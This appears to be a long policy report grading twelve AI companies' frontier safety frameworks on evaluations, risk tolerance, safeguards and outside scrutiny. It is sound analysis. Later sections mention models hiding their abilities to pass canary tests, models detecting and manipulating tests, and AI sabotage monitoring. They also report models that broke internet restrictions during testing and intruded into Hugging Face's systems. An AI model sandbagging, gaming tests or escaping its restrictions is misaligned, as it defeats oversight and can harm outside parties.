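OpenAI received the score of 90. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and helps it through long tasks). If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, because outsiders will be able to do the same. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling, on capabilities", because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

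Anthropic and Microsoft got 75. Anthropic's testers assume that "jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities", so they remove the model's safety training before testing it. They also consider what fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting would add. Anthropic lost marks for giving no quantities, such as how much computing power it spends on fine-tuning. Amazon got 25. It promises "maximal capability evaluations" but doesn't explain what makes them maximal. Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI all got 0.

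Anthropic got 100 for how often it tests its models, the only perfect score among the 780 marks. Version 2.2 of its policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The graders wanted a schedule based on both time and scale, and their checklist gives six months as an example. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had set a stricter interval of three months.

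Naver came second with 90, for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft got 75 for testing at least every six months. Magic, which tests quarterly, and G42 both got 50. The other seven companies scored 10 or less.

Naver commits to frequent tests but got 0 for showing that those tests would reveal what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI describes the most thorough tests of any company but got 0 for frequency. It promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" when techniques improve but sets no interval, even though it regards each result as a lower bound, which is a good reason to test again.

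## Risk tolerance

A company's risk tolerance is the limit it sets on how much danger it will accept. None of the twelve companies stated one in full. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% in this area, with a median of 7%.

### What a full statement contains

The study's example of a complete risk tolerance is "<1% chance of >$500M economic damage per year". It includes the type of harm (deaths would need a separate limit), the amount of damage, the limit on its probability, and the period. The period matters because a 1% chance every year adds up to almost 10% over a decade.

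The example doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole company, and a company with a limit for each model could double its total risk by releasing two. It also treats a loss of $600 million the same as a loss of $600 billion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that regulators in other industries usually set several pairs of probability and severity, at least for deaths, so that worse outcomes have to be less likely. With hypothetical numbers, a company might allow a 1% annual chance of damage above $500 million but only a 0.01% annual chance of damage above $50 billion. Probability times severity is $5 million a year in both cases.

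Some industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, the UK's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

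A risk tolerance describes what might happen to people, unlike a capability threshold, which describes a model. The same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Companies have sometimes blurred the two. Koessler and colleagues, who call a risk tolerance a "risk threshold", point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used that term for capability thresholds.

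A risk tolerance needs a probability as well as a severity, so a description of a bad outcome is not enough. For example, a company that promises to prevent pandemics has not said whether it would release a model with a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one.

### How the companies scored

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation, or 8.75% of the total score. 80% of the risk tolerance score depends on how well a company defines its tolerance. The graders gave three equally weighted marks for the definition: one for describing the tolerance in words, one for attaching a probability to a described scenario, and one for putting numbers on both probability and severity. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance.

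| Company | In words | Scenario with a probability | Probability times severity | Process | Risk tolerance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| xAI | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Magic | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4% |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

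Meta's marks for defining its risk tolerance average 28. These marks have a weight of 0.8, and Meta scored zero for its process, so its overall score is 22. Google DeepMind's marks for definition were 10, 0 and 0, which average 3.3 and contribute 2.7 points. Its process score of 5 adds 1 point, for a total of 3.7, which rounds to 4.

The scores are this low mainly because companies don't give a probability. A company that gives none can get little or nothing for two of the three marks, so even a perfect description in words would earn only 27%. Anthropic came first overall but got 7% here because its capability levels imply a tolerance that it never states.

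The graders accept a single risk tolerance that applies to every danger, so a company could earn up to seven points of the total score by adding one sentence with the right numbers to its framework. That would raise Amazon from 18% to about 24%, level with G42 in third place. It would do little for safety unless Amazon also used the tolerance to set its capability thresholds, which the graders marked separately.

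### What four companies wrote

Meta got the highest score by listing six "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent". One is the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice, including fully patched software and multi-factor login. Investigators could probably agree on whether that had happened, but they would have more trouble with "widespread economic damage" from scams, because Meta doesn't define "widespread". The list also gives no maximum acceptable probability for any of these outcomes. Taken literally, it implies that Meta accepts no chance of them at all, a policy under which a company could hardly release a capable model.

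xAI gives the most precise figures for harm. It is concerned with cyberterrorism and weapons of mass destruction that cause "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". However, xAI uses these figures to pick out dangerous user requests. It focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such an event, and the graders treated this as an implied tolerance. A reader could check whether a particular disaster was large enough to count, but not how small a risk has to be before xAI considers it trivial. Nor could a reader work out how much risk xAI would accept from all its users' requests combined. For the danger of losing control of a model, xAI sets no tolerance at all.

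xAI does state numerical "risk acceptance criteria", but these are test results. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. An outsider could probably check the MASK figure, though not the other one, because xAI uses an internal benchmark for it. Even so, xAI doesn't explain why a model that lies 49% of the time on this test would be safe enough to release.

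OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition is specific enough that a reader could usually tell whether a past disaster met it, but the framework sets no limit on how likely such a disaster may become. It requires only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also makes its leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks", so it openly expects some risk to remain.

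Google DeepMind is the vaguest of the four. It considers its safeguards against misuse adequate when they have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level", but it defines neither severe harm nor an acceptable level. It is clearer about misalignment, for which it sets no limit. It calls those capability levels exploratory and writes that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Google DeepMind got no credit for this approach, though it might well defend it as honesty about an immature field.

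The graders did not score these texts entirely consistently. On the criterion for giving a scenario with a probability, OpenAI got 10 because it put rough numbers on severe harm, but xAI got 0 even though its numbers on harm were more exact. Meta got 10 for hoping to encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits", which is not itself quantification. Giving xAI the same 10 as OpenAI would put both companies at 16%.

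Nobody can rank these companies by how cautious they are without knowing what probability of harm each one accepts. OpenAI's definition of severe harm involves at least 200 times as much economic damage as xAI's figure, but OpenAI would still be much more cautious than xAI if it accepted a one-in-a-million chance of harm at its threshold and xAI accepted a one-in-100 chance at its own.

### Why companies should state a tolerance

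The argument for stating a tolerance goes roughly like this:

1. Any company that releases a capable model accepts some risk, whether or not it names an amount.
2. Most of the people who could be harmed are outside the company, so they have a legitimate interest in that amount.
3. A company that decides what is acceptable after seeing its test results will be tempted to accept whatever they show.
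4. Capability thresholds alone don't settle the matter, because a company might set them at very different levels of risk for different dangers without noticing.
5. Companies should therefore state in advance how much risk they will accept, and use this to decide where their capability thresholds belong.

Every release carries some risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that deploys a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will use it to acquire a biological weapon. Even if the company never writes down such a figure, its choice of safeguards implies one, but outsiders can't easily work it out.

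The point about temptation is also plausible, but a fixed limit does not remove the temptation. A company that has promised to stay below 1% has a strong reason to produce an estimate of 0.9%, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Besides stating a limit in its framework, a company would probably need someone independent to make or check the estimate.

The point about capability thresholds is a stronger argument for estimating risk than for stating a limit. If a company measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can see whether it is being much stricter about one than the other. But as Koessler and colleagues concede, it can do this without committing to any maximum. The case for a public limit therefore rests mostly on accountability. A public limit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own estimates,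 and it lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes the limit.

Setting a risk tolerance might also benefit companies. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly set capability thresholds by asking whether a model could cause a catastrophe, with little attention to how likely that was. This can make the thresholds stricter than they need to be, for example if the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it. Since a risk tolerance doesn't require particular safeguards, a company can also replace old safeguards with better ones without rewriting its commitment.

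### The trouble with the probabilities

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough for a limit to mean much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the fullest account of the problem. Two of its authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also worked on SaferAI's grading, so some of the people raising these doubts want companies to quantify risk.

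Researchers can already produce rough estimates for cyberattacks. In one method that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They then ask experts how an AI with particular test scores would change these numbers. Suppose 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year. If a model doubled the success rate, it would add $10 million a year, and a company could compare that increase with a limit on expected damage.

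The right numbers are hard to find. Benchmarks can show that a model has an ability, but they are a poor guide to how often someone will use it to cause harm. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI helped find or exploit them. Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. The estimates also can't be checked against past events, as an insurer checks a flood model against flood records, because the AI catastrophes they are meant to prevent have not happened.

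Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent, including the chances of success at each step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, it succeeds 0.1% of the time when the steps are independent, but 10% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. A company with a tolerance of 1% would therefore be well within its limit under the first assumption and ten times over it under the second.

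Some workshop participants also worried that current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because analysts can model only some of the ways things might go wrong. Anyone enforcing a limit could therefore use the estimate to show that a company has exceeded its tolerance, but not that the company is within it.

A company can decide on a risk tolerance, such as not accepting a 1% chance of a disaster, before anyone knows how to calculate that chance. But the limit won't constrain the company much if nobody can compare it with an estimate.

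Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define a risk tolerance, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them, and companies can give the estimates more weight as the methods improve. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements, although most industries compare a risk estimate directly with a limit before going ahead.

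Jackson and colleagues add that crude models can be useful even when their totals are wrong. Two models might produce very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most effective at preventing it. But they recognize that setting or enforcing a limit may require cautious, upper-end estimates, which current methods are poorly suited to producing. Their reply therefore supports risk modeling better than it supports strict numerical limits.

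The objection seems strong enough to rule out using a number as the sole test for releasing a model, at least for now. It is a much weaker reason for giving no number at all, since a company could publish its limit and state openly how uncertain its estimates are.

### A scenario with a probability

A company that finds a full statement too ambitious could describe a scenario in words and attach a probability to it. For example, it might commit to keeping the yearly chance that its models enable an unskilled person to make a known biological weapon below an illustrative figure of one in 10,000. It would not have to predict how many people the weapon would kill. It could also give a range, such as 1% to 5%, if a single figure would suggest too much precision.

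Koessler and colleagues observe that the likelihood of a harmful event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the harm itself. But a limit on the event's likelihood is harder to choose, because a company can't sensibly decide how often it would tolerate someone making a biological weapon without some idea of how much harm would follow.

Meta is probably closest to doing this, because it has already written the scenarios. If it gave each of its six outcomes a probability and got full marks for them, its risk tolerance score would rise from 22% to about 47%, but its total score would rise by only about two points, to 23%.

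### Who chooses the limit

Setting a risk tolerance also involves value judgments that better estimates can't settle, such as how far a model's benefits justify its dangers, how much money a company should spend to reduce a risk, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues think that companies should start experimenting with limits now, but that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

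Google DeepMind's 10 was the only score above 0 for consulting the public or regulators. It earned this by drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums when it updates its framework. The score is generous, because neither involves asking the public or a regulator what risk they would accept. The zeros for explaining departures from other industries' norms are mostly due to the missing probabilities, since a company that gives no probability of harm can't explain why it accepts a higher one than an airline does.

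The rules that companies follow put little pressure on them to state a numerical risk tolerance. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by model capabilities instead of risk estimates. The EU's Code of Practice calls for risk acceptance criteria, a broader idea than a risk tolerance, and its capability tiers can serve as such criteria. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modeling risk but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what they are. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an event.

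Frameworks published in 2026 probably still lack a full risk tolerance, which pairs a probability with a severity. Jackson and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and they cite "meaningful uplift" as wording too vague to enforce consistently. The gaps that the Future of Life Institute found in the updated frameworks also support this conclusion. Neither group checked every framework for such a pairing, so one of the newer documents could be an exception.

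## Danger thresholds, safeguards and unforeseen risks

A risk tolerance affects a company's decisions only if the company turns it into testable limits. Stelling and colleagues therefore checked whether each framework pairs a measurable capability threshold with a safeguard threshold, and whether it gives reason to believe that the pair keeps risk within the tolerance. Most companies described some version of both thresholds in words, but few used numbers, and none showed that its pairs would keep risk within its tolerance.

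### A complete pair

In an invented example of a full pair, a company accepts at most a 1% chance per year that its model makes possible a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. Its analysts think that 20 criminal groups would try, and that each would have a 1% chance per year of succeeding if it had free use of a model at the capability threshold. That gives 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 expected successes a year, or about an 18% chance of at least one. If safeguards stop all but 4% of the groups from getting useful help, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.008 and the yearly chance to about 0.8%, just inside the limit.

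| Part of the pair | Invented example | What the twelve frameworks offer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model breaks into half of a set of well-defended test networks without human help | Descriptions in words from most companies, partial numbers from four |
| Safeguard threshold for misuse | At most 4% of expert teams get useful help with an attack | Targets in words, almost no numbers |
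| Safeguard threshold for theft | Security that would stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing the weights | Reasonable targets in words from seven companies |
| The safeguards | Named filters, monitoring and access controls, with test results | Lists of measures, with little evidence that they would be enough |
| Reason the pair is enough | The calculation above, with evidence for each number | Nothing comparable |

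The company needs both safeguard thresholds, because a group that stole the weights could remove the filters. It also needs some room for error. If real criminals are more skilled than the test teams and 8% of them get through, the risk is 1.6%, and the company has exceeded its limit without noticing. The graders therefore wanted companies to state a level of confidence along with their argument, and possibly to include a safety margin.

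### Capability thresholds

No company scored above 50 for describing its capability thresholds in words. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each got 50, partly because they use several levels of danger that trigger different responses. Amazon got 25. It has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although these weapons are made in very different ways.

Numerical thresholds are rarer. Amazon, Anthropic, Magic and OpenAI scored 25 for them, and the other eight companies scored 10 or less. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on whether a model gives "material uplift", meaning help beyond what people could get from an internet search or other existing tools. The graders gave Amazon credit because it could measure this in a trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't. But Amazon's framework doesn't specify how much uplift is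 material, so a reader could not tell whether a model that raised the share of people who finish a task from 10% to 15% had crossed the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues' marks for quantified thresholds are not entirely consistent. They gave Meta 0 on this criterion but list more clearly quantified thresholds among the company's strengths.

A model can cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement either by being a superhuman research agent or by producing a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether a model had met this speed test, but the result would come too late to be a good warning, and OpenAI calls the test a lagging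 indicator. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the trend would already have gone through about three generations. For an early warning, OpenAI would have to rely on the much vaguer "superhuman" test.

Anthropic has since written a similar threshold that should trigger earlier. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted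 a year. Because Anthropic's threshold includes expected progress, the company can act before the acceleration happens, but outsiders will find an expectation harder to check than a record of past progress.

Anthropic still defines its other thresholds qualitatively. One is whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds, who can develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of assigning the model to a fixed safety level. This is candid, but it makes the company's decisions harder to predict.

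Even an exact capability threshold can go out of date if the world around the model changes. In the invented example, 40 criminal groups instead of 20 would double the risk. Only Google DeepMind (50) and Meta (25) scored above 10 for tracking such changes. Meta acknowledges, for instance, that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

### Safeguard thresholds

A company can list many protections without specifying what they must achieve. OpenAI scored 40% for its security measures but only 5% for its security thresholds. It describes multi-factor login, separated networks and outside audits, but doesn't say which attackers these measures must stop. G42 scored 90% for the wording of its thresholds. At one level, the company must make it "highly unlikely" that anyone, including a state-sponsored organization, could obtain the model weights.

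In August 2026, OpenAI had to work out many of the security requirements for Astra while jobs were on hold. It could have started this work sooner if it had defined its Critical security standard in 2025, though the work would still have been necessary.

Google DeepMind got 50 for putting numbers on its security thresholds, Anthropic got 10, and everyone else got 0. Google DeepMind scored by citing security levels from RAND, a research institute that ranks protections for model weights by how capable an attacker they should stop. The score seems generous, since a level on this scale does not measure how likely a theft would be.

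For misuse, OpenAI got 75 for describing three targets in words:

- **Robustness:** users can't get dangerous help, even with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals).
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, monitors catch the user before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- **Trust-based access:** only people who are unlikely to misuse the model can use it.

No company scored above 10 for setting numerical targets for its safeguards. OpenAI scored 10 for seeking monitors with "a high recall rate", meaning they catch most harmful behavior, but did not say how high. The graders were looking for something like a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

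xAI's score of 0 is probably too low, because its limit on answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry (fewer than 1 in 20) is a measurable target for a safeguard. The criterion calls for a number matched to each capability threshold, which could justify a low mark but hardly a 0.

Anthropic's newer policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. If a model could help a team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security roughly at RAND's level 4. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons, applied to more kinds of use. It expects to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned models. It does not say whether it expects to meet them for new weapons,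 where an attack could be as deadly as COVID-19 or worse.

### Whether the pair is enough

Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50, for showing that a pair of thresholds keeps risk within the tolerance. Six companies scored 10 or less. Google DeepMind argues that someone who obtained a sufficiently capable model could use it to build even more powerful ones, so it recommends much stronger security. This is a reason to increase security, but it doesn't show how much risk would remain.

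No company could have earned full marks here, because that requires showing that risk is below a stated tolerance, and no company states a complete one. The low scores therefore partly reflect the same gap that lowered the scores for risk tolerance. Even without a complete tolerance, a company could have given evidence that its safeguards would cut a particular risk by, for example, 90%.

Most companies publish very little about their risk models. Meta scored highest for risk modeling at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. Meta starts with an outcome, then describes a scenario that could lead to it and the ability that scenario would require. For an attack on a well-protected corporate network, the scenario is a fully automated operation to extort the company or steal its most valuable secrets, done quickly or for much less than criminals now charge. The ability to watch for is solving complex hacking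 challenges as well as a professional does. xAI divides the path to a biological or chemical weapon into planning, circumvention, materials and methods, and names the outside experts who helped. Neither company gives probabilities for the steps, and no company publishes likelihood and severity scores for its risk models.

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the numbers. Scenario-based estimation simulates an attack many times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range based on expert estimates, and produces a range of expected damage. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. Because the factors can include defenses, a company could compare the chance of exceeding its limit with and without a given safeguard, which is close to what a justified pair requires.

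Such networks quickly become hard to fill in. A yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to estimate most of them from very little data. Standard networks also cannot represent loops, such as attackers adapting to a safeguard and defenders responding. A real version of the 0.8% estimate would probably have a range extending well past 1%. A company could still publish the reasoning so that readers could at least see which assumptions matter most.

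### Three kinds of safeguard

Companies scored much better on some kinds of protection than on others. The table's medians for containment and deployment come from the published company scores.

| Safeguard | Lowest | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment measures, against theft of the weights | 0% (Naver, xAI) | 28% | 74% (Amazon) | 74% |
| Deployment measures, against misuse | 10% (Naver) | 25% | 40% (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI) | 40% |
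| Assurance processes, against loss of control | 0% (Cohere, Naver, xAI) | 6% | 30% (OpenAI) | 38% |

xAI writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" without explaining what they are, and Naver describes no containment measures.

The highest score for deployment measures is 40%, shared by three companies. Each got 50% for describing its measures and 25% for proving that they work, which gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40. Their descriptions cover only some thresholds or leave the company free to do something else. OpenAI calls its list "potential safeguards", and Google DeepMind lists measures that its response "may include". As proof, the graders suggested experiments showing that a certain amount of training makes a model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks, but no company had comparable evidence.

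Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies describe containment more precisely because security teams can borrow from cybersecurity, while AI misuse has no equivalent older field. The highest scores fit this explanation. Companies have protected valuable data from thieves for decades, but only recently have they needed to stop chatbots from explaining how to make pathogens.

This explanation fits the typical company less well, since the median for containment is only about three points higher than the median for deployment. The gap at the top also depends heavily on Amazon. Without Amazon's marks, the peer ceiling for containment would fall from 74% to 55%, which is still above 40% but much closer to it. The older field also seems to help companies list their measures more than prove them. Amazon got 50 for proof of containment, but no other company got more than 25, which was also the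 highest mark for proof of deployment measures.

Naver and xAI could have borrowed from cybersecurity too. Perhaps they did and kept the details private to avoid helping attackers. But Amazon published nearly three pages of details, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain why Naver and xAI said almost nothing.

The explanation is most convincing for assurance processes, since no older industry had to worry that its product might deceive the people testing it. The graders looked for a plan stating the capability level at which a company would need these processes, why it expected to have them in time, and what technical milestones it would have to reach first. No company scored more than 25 for such a plan. Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches" to its highest level of misalignment risk. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" for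 safety but gave no road map for producing one.

OpenAI came first by listing five claims that could show that a model would not cause severe harm through misalignment. The company could argue that the model cannot act autonomously, that it shares human values, that it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm, that people and other AI systems would catch harmful behavior, or that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm. OpenAI also suggests tests such as a "canary evaluation", in which the model tries to get past deliberately weakened versions of the company's security controls. If it fails, the real controls will probably hold.

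This is sensible because it builds in a safety margin, but it only works if the model performs as well as it can. A model that hid its abilities would pass. As models improve, developers will also no longer be able to make some of the five claims. OpenAI could hardly argue, for example, that Astra is unable to act autonomously.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy goes into more detail than the one SaferAI graded. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The evidence could include code review, monitoring, tests of whether a model can commit sabotage unnoticed, and signs that it doesn't tend to deceive. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behavior by employees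 or models. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for misaligned models but won't guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

### Dangers nobody has listed

Thresholds cover only the dangers a company has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues therefore looked for open-ended red teaming, in which experts explore a new model without a list of dangers to test for. These experts might notice, for example, that a model can now take in much longer documents and so learn a dangerous task from examples in a prompt. The criteria for doing this before release carry 5% of the total weight, and nine of the twelve companies scored 0 on them. Amazon scored 10%, and G42 and Nvidia scored 7% each. Amazon got credit for saying that its testers help in "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities", though this is not quite a commitment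 to look for new kinds of danger.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, promised a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk, and warned that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The 2025 version dropped this emphasis, and the graders say keeping it would have raised OpenAI's score. Anthropic researchers described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but version 2.2 of the company's policy did not commit to it. Both companies may well still use these practices.

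Few companies mention unknown dangers, perhaps because they can't guarantee finding them. But a company could commit to looking, for example by giving ten outside experts two weeks with each major model before release. This would probably cost very little compared with training the model.

Meta scored highest on catching new dangers after release, with 63%. G42 and Cohere followed with 25% each, and no other company scored above 10%. Meta holds workshops with outside experts on new threats, and says it may add "entirely new risk domains" and design tests for them. But it starts this process only for models that could help someone carry out an attack from start to finish. A model that helped with four steps of a five-step attack would not qualify, even if criminals could easily do the fifth themselves.

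Meta scored 0 on searching for unforeseen risks before release. A later search is a poor substitute because a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so anything it discovers afterward will mostly help with the next model.

### Dangers left out on purpose

A company may also choose not to cover a danger it knows about. OpenAI got the highest mark, 50, for explaining such decisions. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get.

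Requiring a danger to be measurable can exclude the dangers people understand least, because they are usually the hardest to measure. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a research list of such dangers, which it promises to study and may track later. Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI all scored 0 on explaining what they left out.

Anthropic scored 25, and the graders criticized it for not explaining why cyberattacks were a lower priority. The four capability thresholds in its 2026 policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research, so cyberattacks still have no threshold of their own. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and it may think most cyberattacks would fall short of that. It now requires its regular Risk Reports to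 state the criteria for choosing which dangers to assess, so readers may eventually get an explanation.

Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomy and self-replication because it says the studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It also objects that research on biological weapons often considers only access to information, not the other steps an attacker would have to take, and doesn't systematically compare a language model with an internet search. The graders gave this explanation a score of 10.

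Much of Cohere's criticism is fair. Jackson and colleagues also object to treating tests of a model's abilities as measurements of risk. OpenAI put long-range autonomy on its research list for nearly the same reason, that the threat models were not yet mature. But OpenAI promised to work on the problem, while Cohere writes that more work is needed and limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Weak evidence for a danger does not show that the danger is absent, which matters especially when the possible harm is very large.

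Cohere could have made a better argument by showing that its models are not capable enough to pose these dangers. It could test its models for autonomy once a year and name a result that would make it reconsider. A company outside the frontier group could reasonably leave autonomy out of its framework on those terms. But the graders point out that Cohere does not say what would make it reconsider.

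## Scrutiny by outsiders

Readers of a safety framework mostly have to take the company's word for how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. Outside scrutiny could help, but the term covers at least four things: testing a model for dangerous abilities, testing whether its safeguards hold up, auditing whether the company followed its own framework, and being free to publish the findings. Without that freedom, the public learns little from the other three.

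A company can offer any of these without the others. It could hire experts to attack its filters and then keep the results secret. It could also publish a report by an auditor who confirmed that every required meeting took place but never examined a model.

GovAI's rubric covers only part of this list. Of its two indicators for external scrutiny, only the one on implementation audits closely matches an item. A grader could count outside tests as empirical evidence for a framework's credibility, but no indicator covers freedom to publish. SaferAI's criteria are more specific.

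| Kind of scrutiny | Closest GovAI indicator | SaferAI criterion | Highest mark | Median | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Empirical evidence | Outsiders vet the test plans | 25 (G42, Magic) | 5 | 0.75% |
| Testing the model | Empirical evidence | Outsiders run or repeat the tests | 50 (Anthropic) | 10 | 0.75% |
| Testing the safeguards | Empirical evidence | Outsiders vet the plans for checking safeguards | 50 (OpenAI) | 0 | 1.5% |
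| Testing the safeguards | Empirical evidence | Outsiders run or repeat those checks | 50 (Anthropic) | 0 | 1.5% |
| Auditing compliance | Implementation audits | The company involves external auditors | 90 (G42) | 10 | 2.5% |
| Freedom to publish | None | The company promises not to interfere with findings | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

### Testing models and safeguards

Anthropic scored highest, at 50, for letting outsiders run or repeat its tests. Amazon and OpenAI each scored 25, and five companies scored 0, including G42, which scored highest on audits. Stelling and colleagues note that even Anthropic and OpenAI left themselves free to decide whether outsiders would take part.

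The top marks for testing safeguards are similar, but the lower marks are worse. OpenAI earned its 50 by promising regular outside assessments of its security, but it made no such promise for its protections against misuse. Anthropic earned its 50 by committing to share evaluation materials publicly. That mark seems generous, because publishing the materials lets others repeat a test but doesn't mean anyone will. Eight companies got 0 on each of these two criteria.

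The wording on outside evaluations was still loose in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using them "as appropriate" and OpenAI as doing so "when available and feasible". A company could skip outside testing and still claim to have followed a framework with this wording.

Even if companies firmly promised to let outsiders test each finished model, those tests would miss some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release. The risk often depends as much on the monitoring and controls around a model as on the model itself. And some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's business is this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion,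 but the Hugging Face incident supports it. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An outsider who received only the final version would have started testing after the break-in.

### Auditing compliance

G42 scored 90 for external audit, Anthropic 75, and Amazon and OpenAI 50 each. Cohere got 25, Nvidia got 0, and the other six got 10 each. The graders wanted outside experts to review the risks, the controls, and whether the company followed its framework.

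Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore check that staff had written a report on a model's capabilities and sent it to the chief executive, but would not have to check whether the report was right. Anthropic could still pass if the tests were too easy and the model was much more dangerous than they suggested. Anthropic lost marks because the review covered adherence but not the risks and controls.

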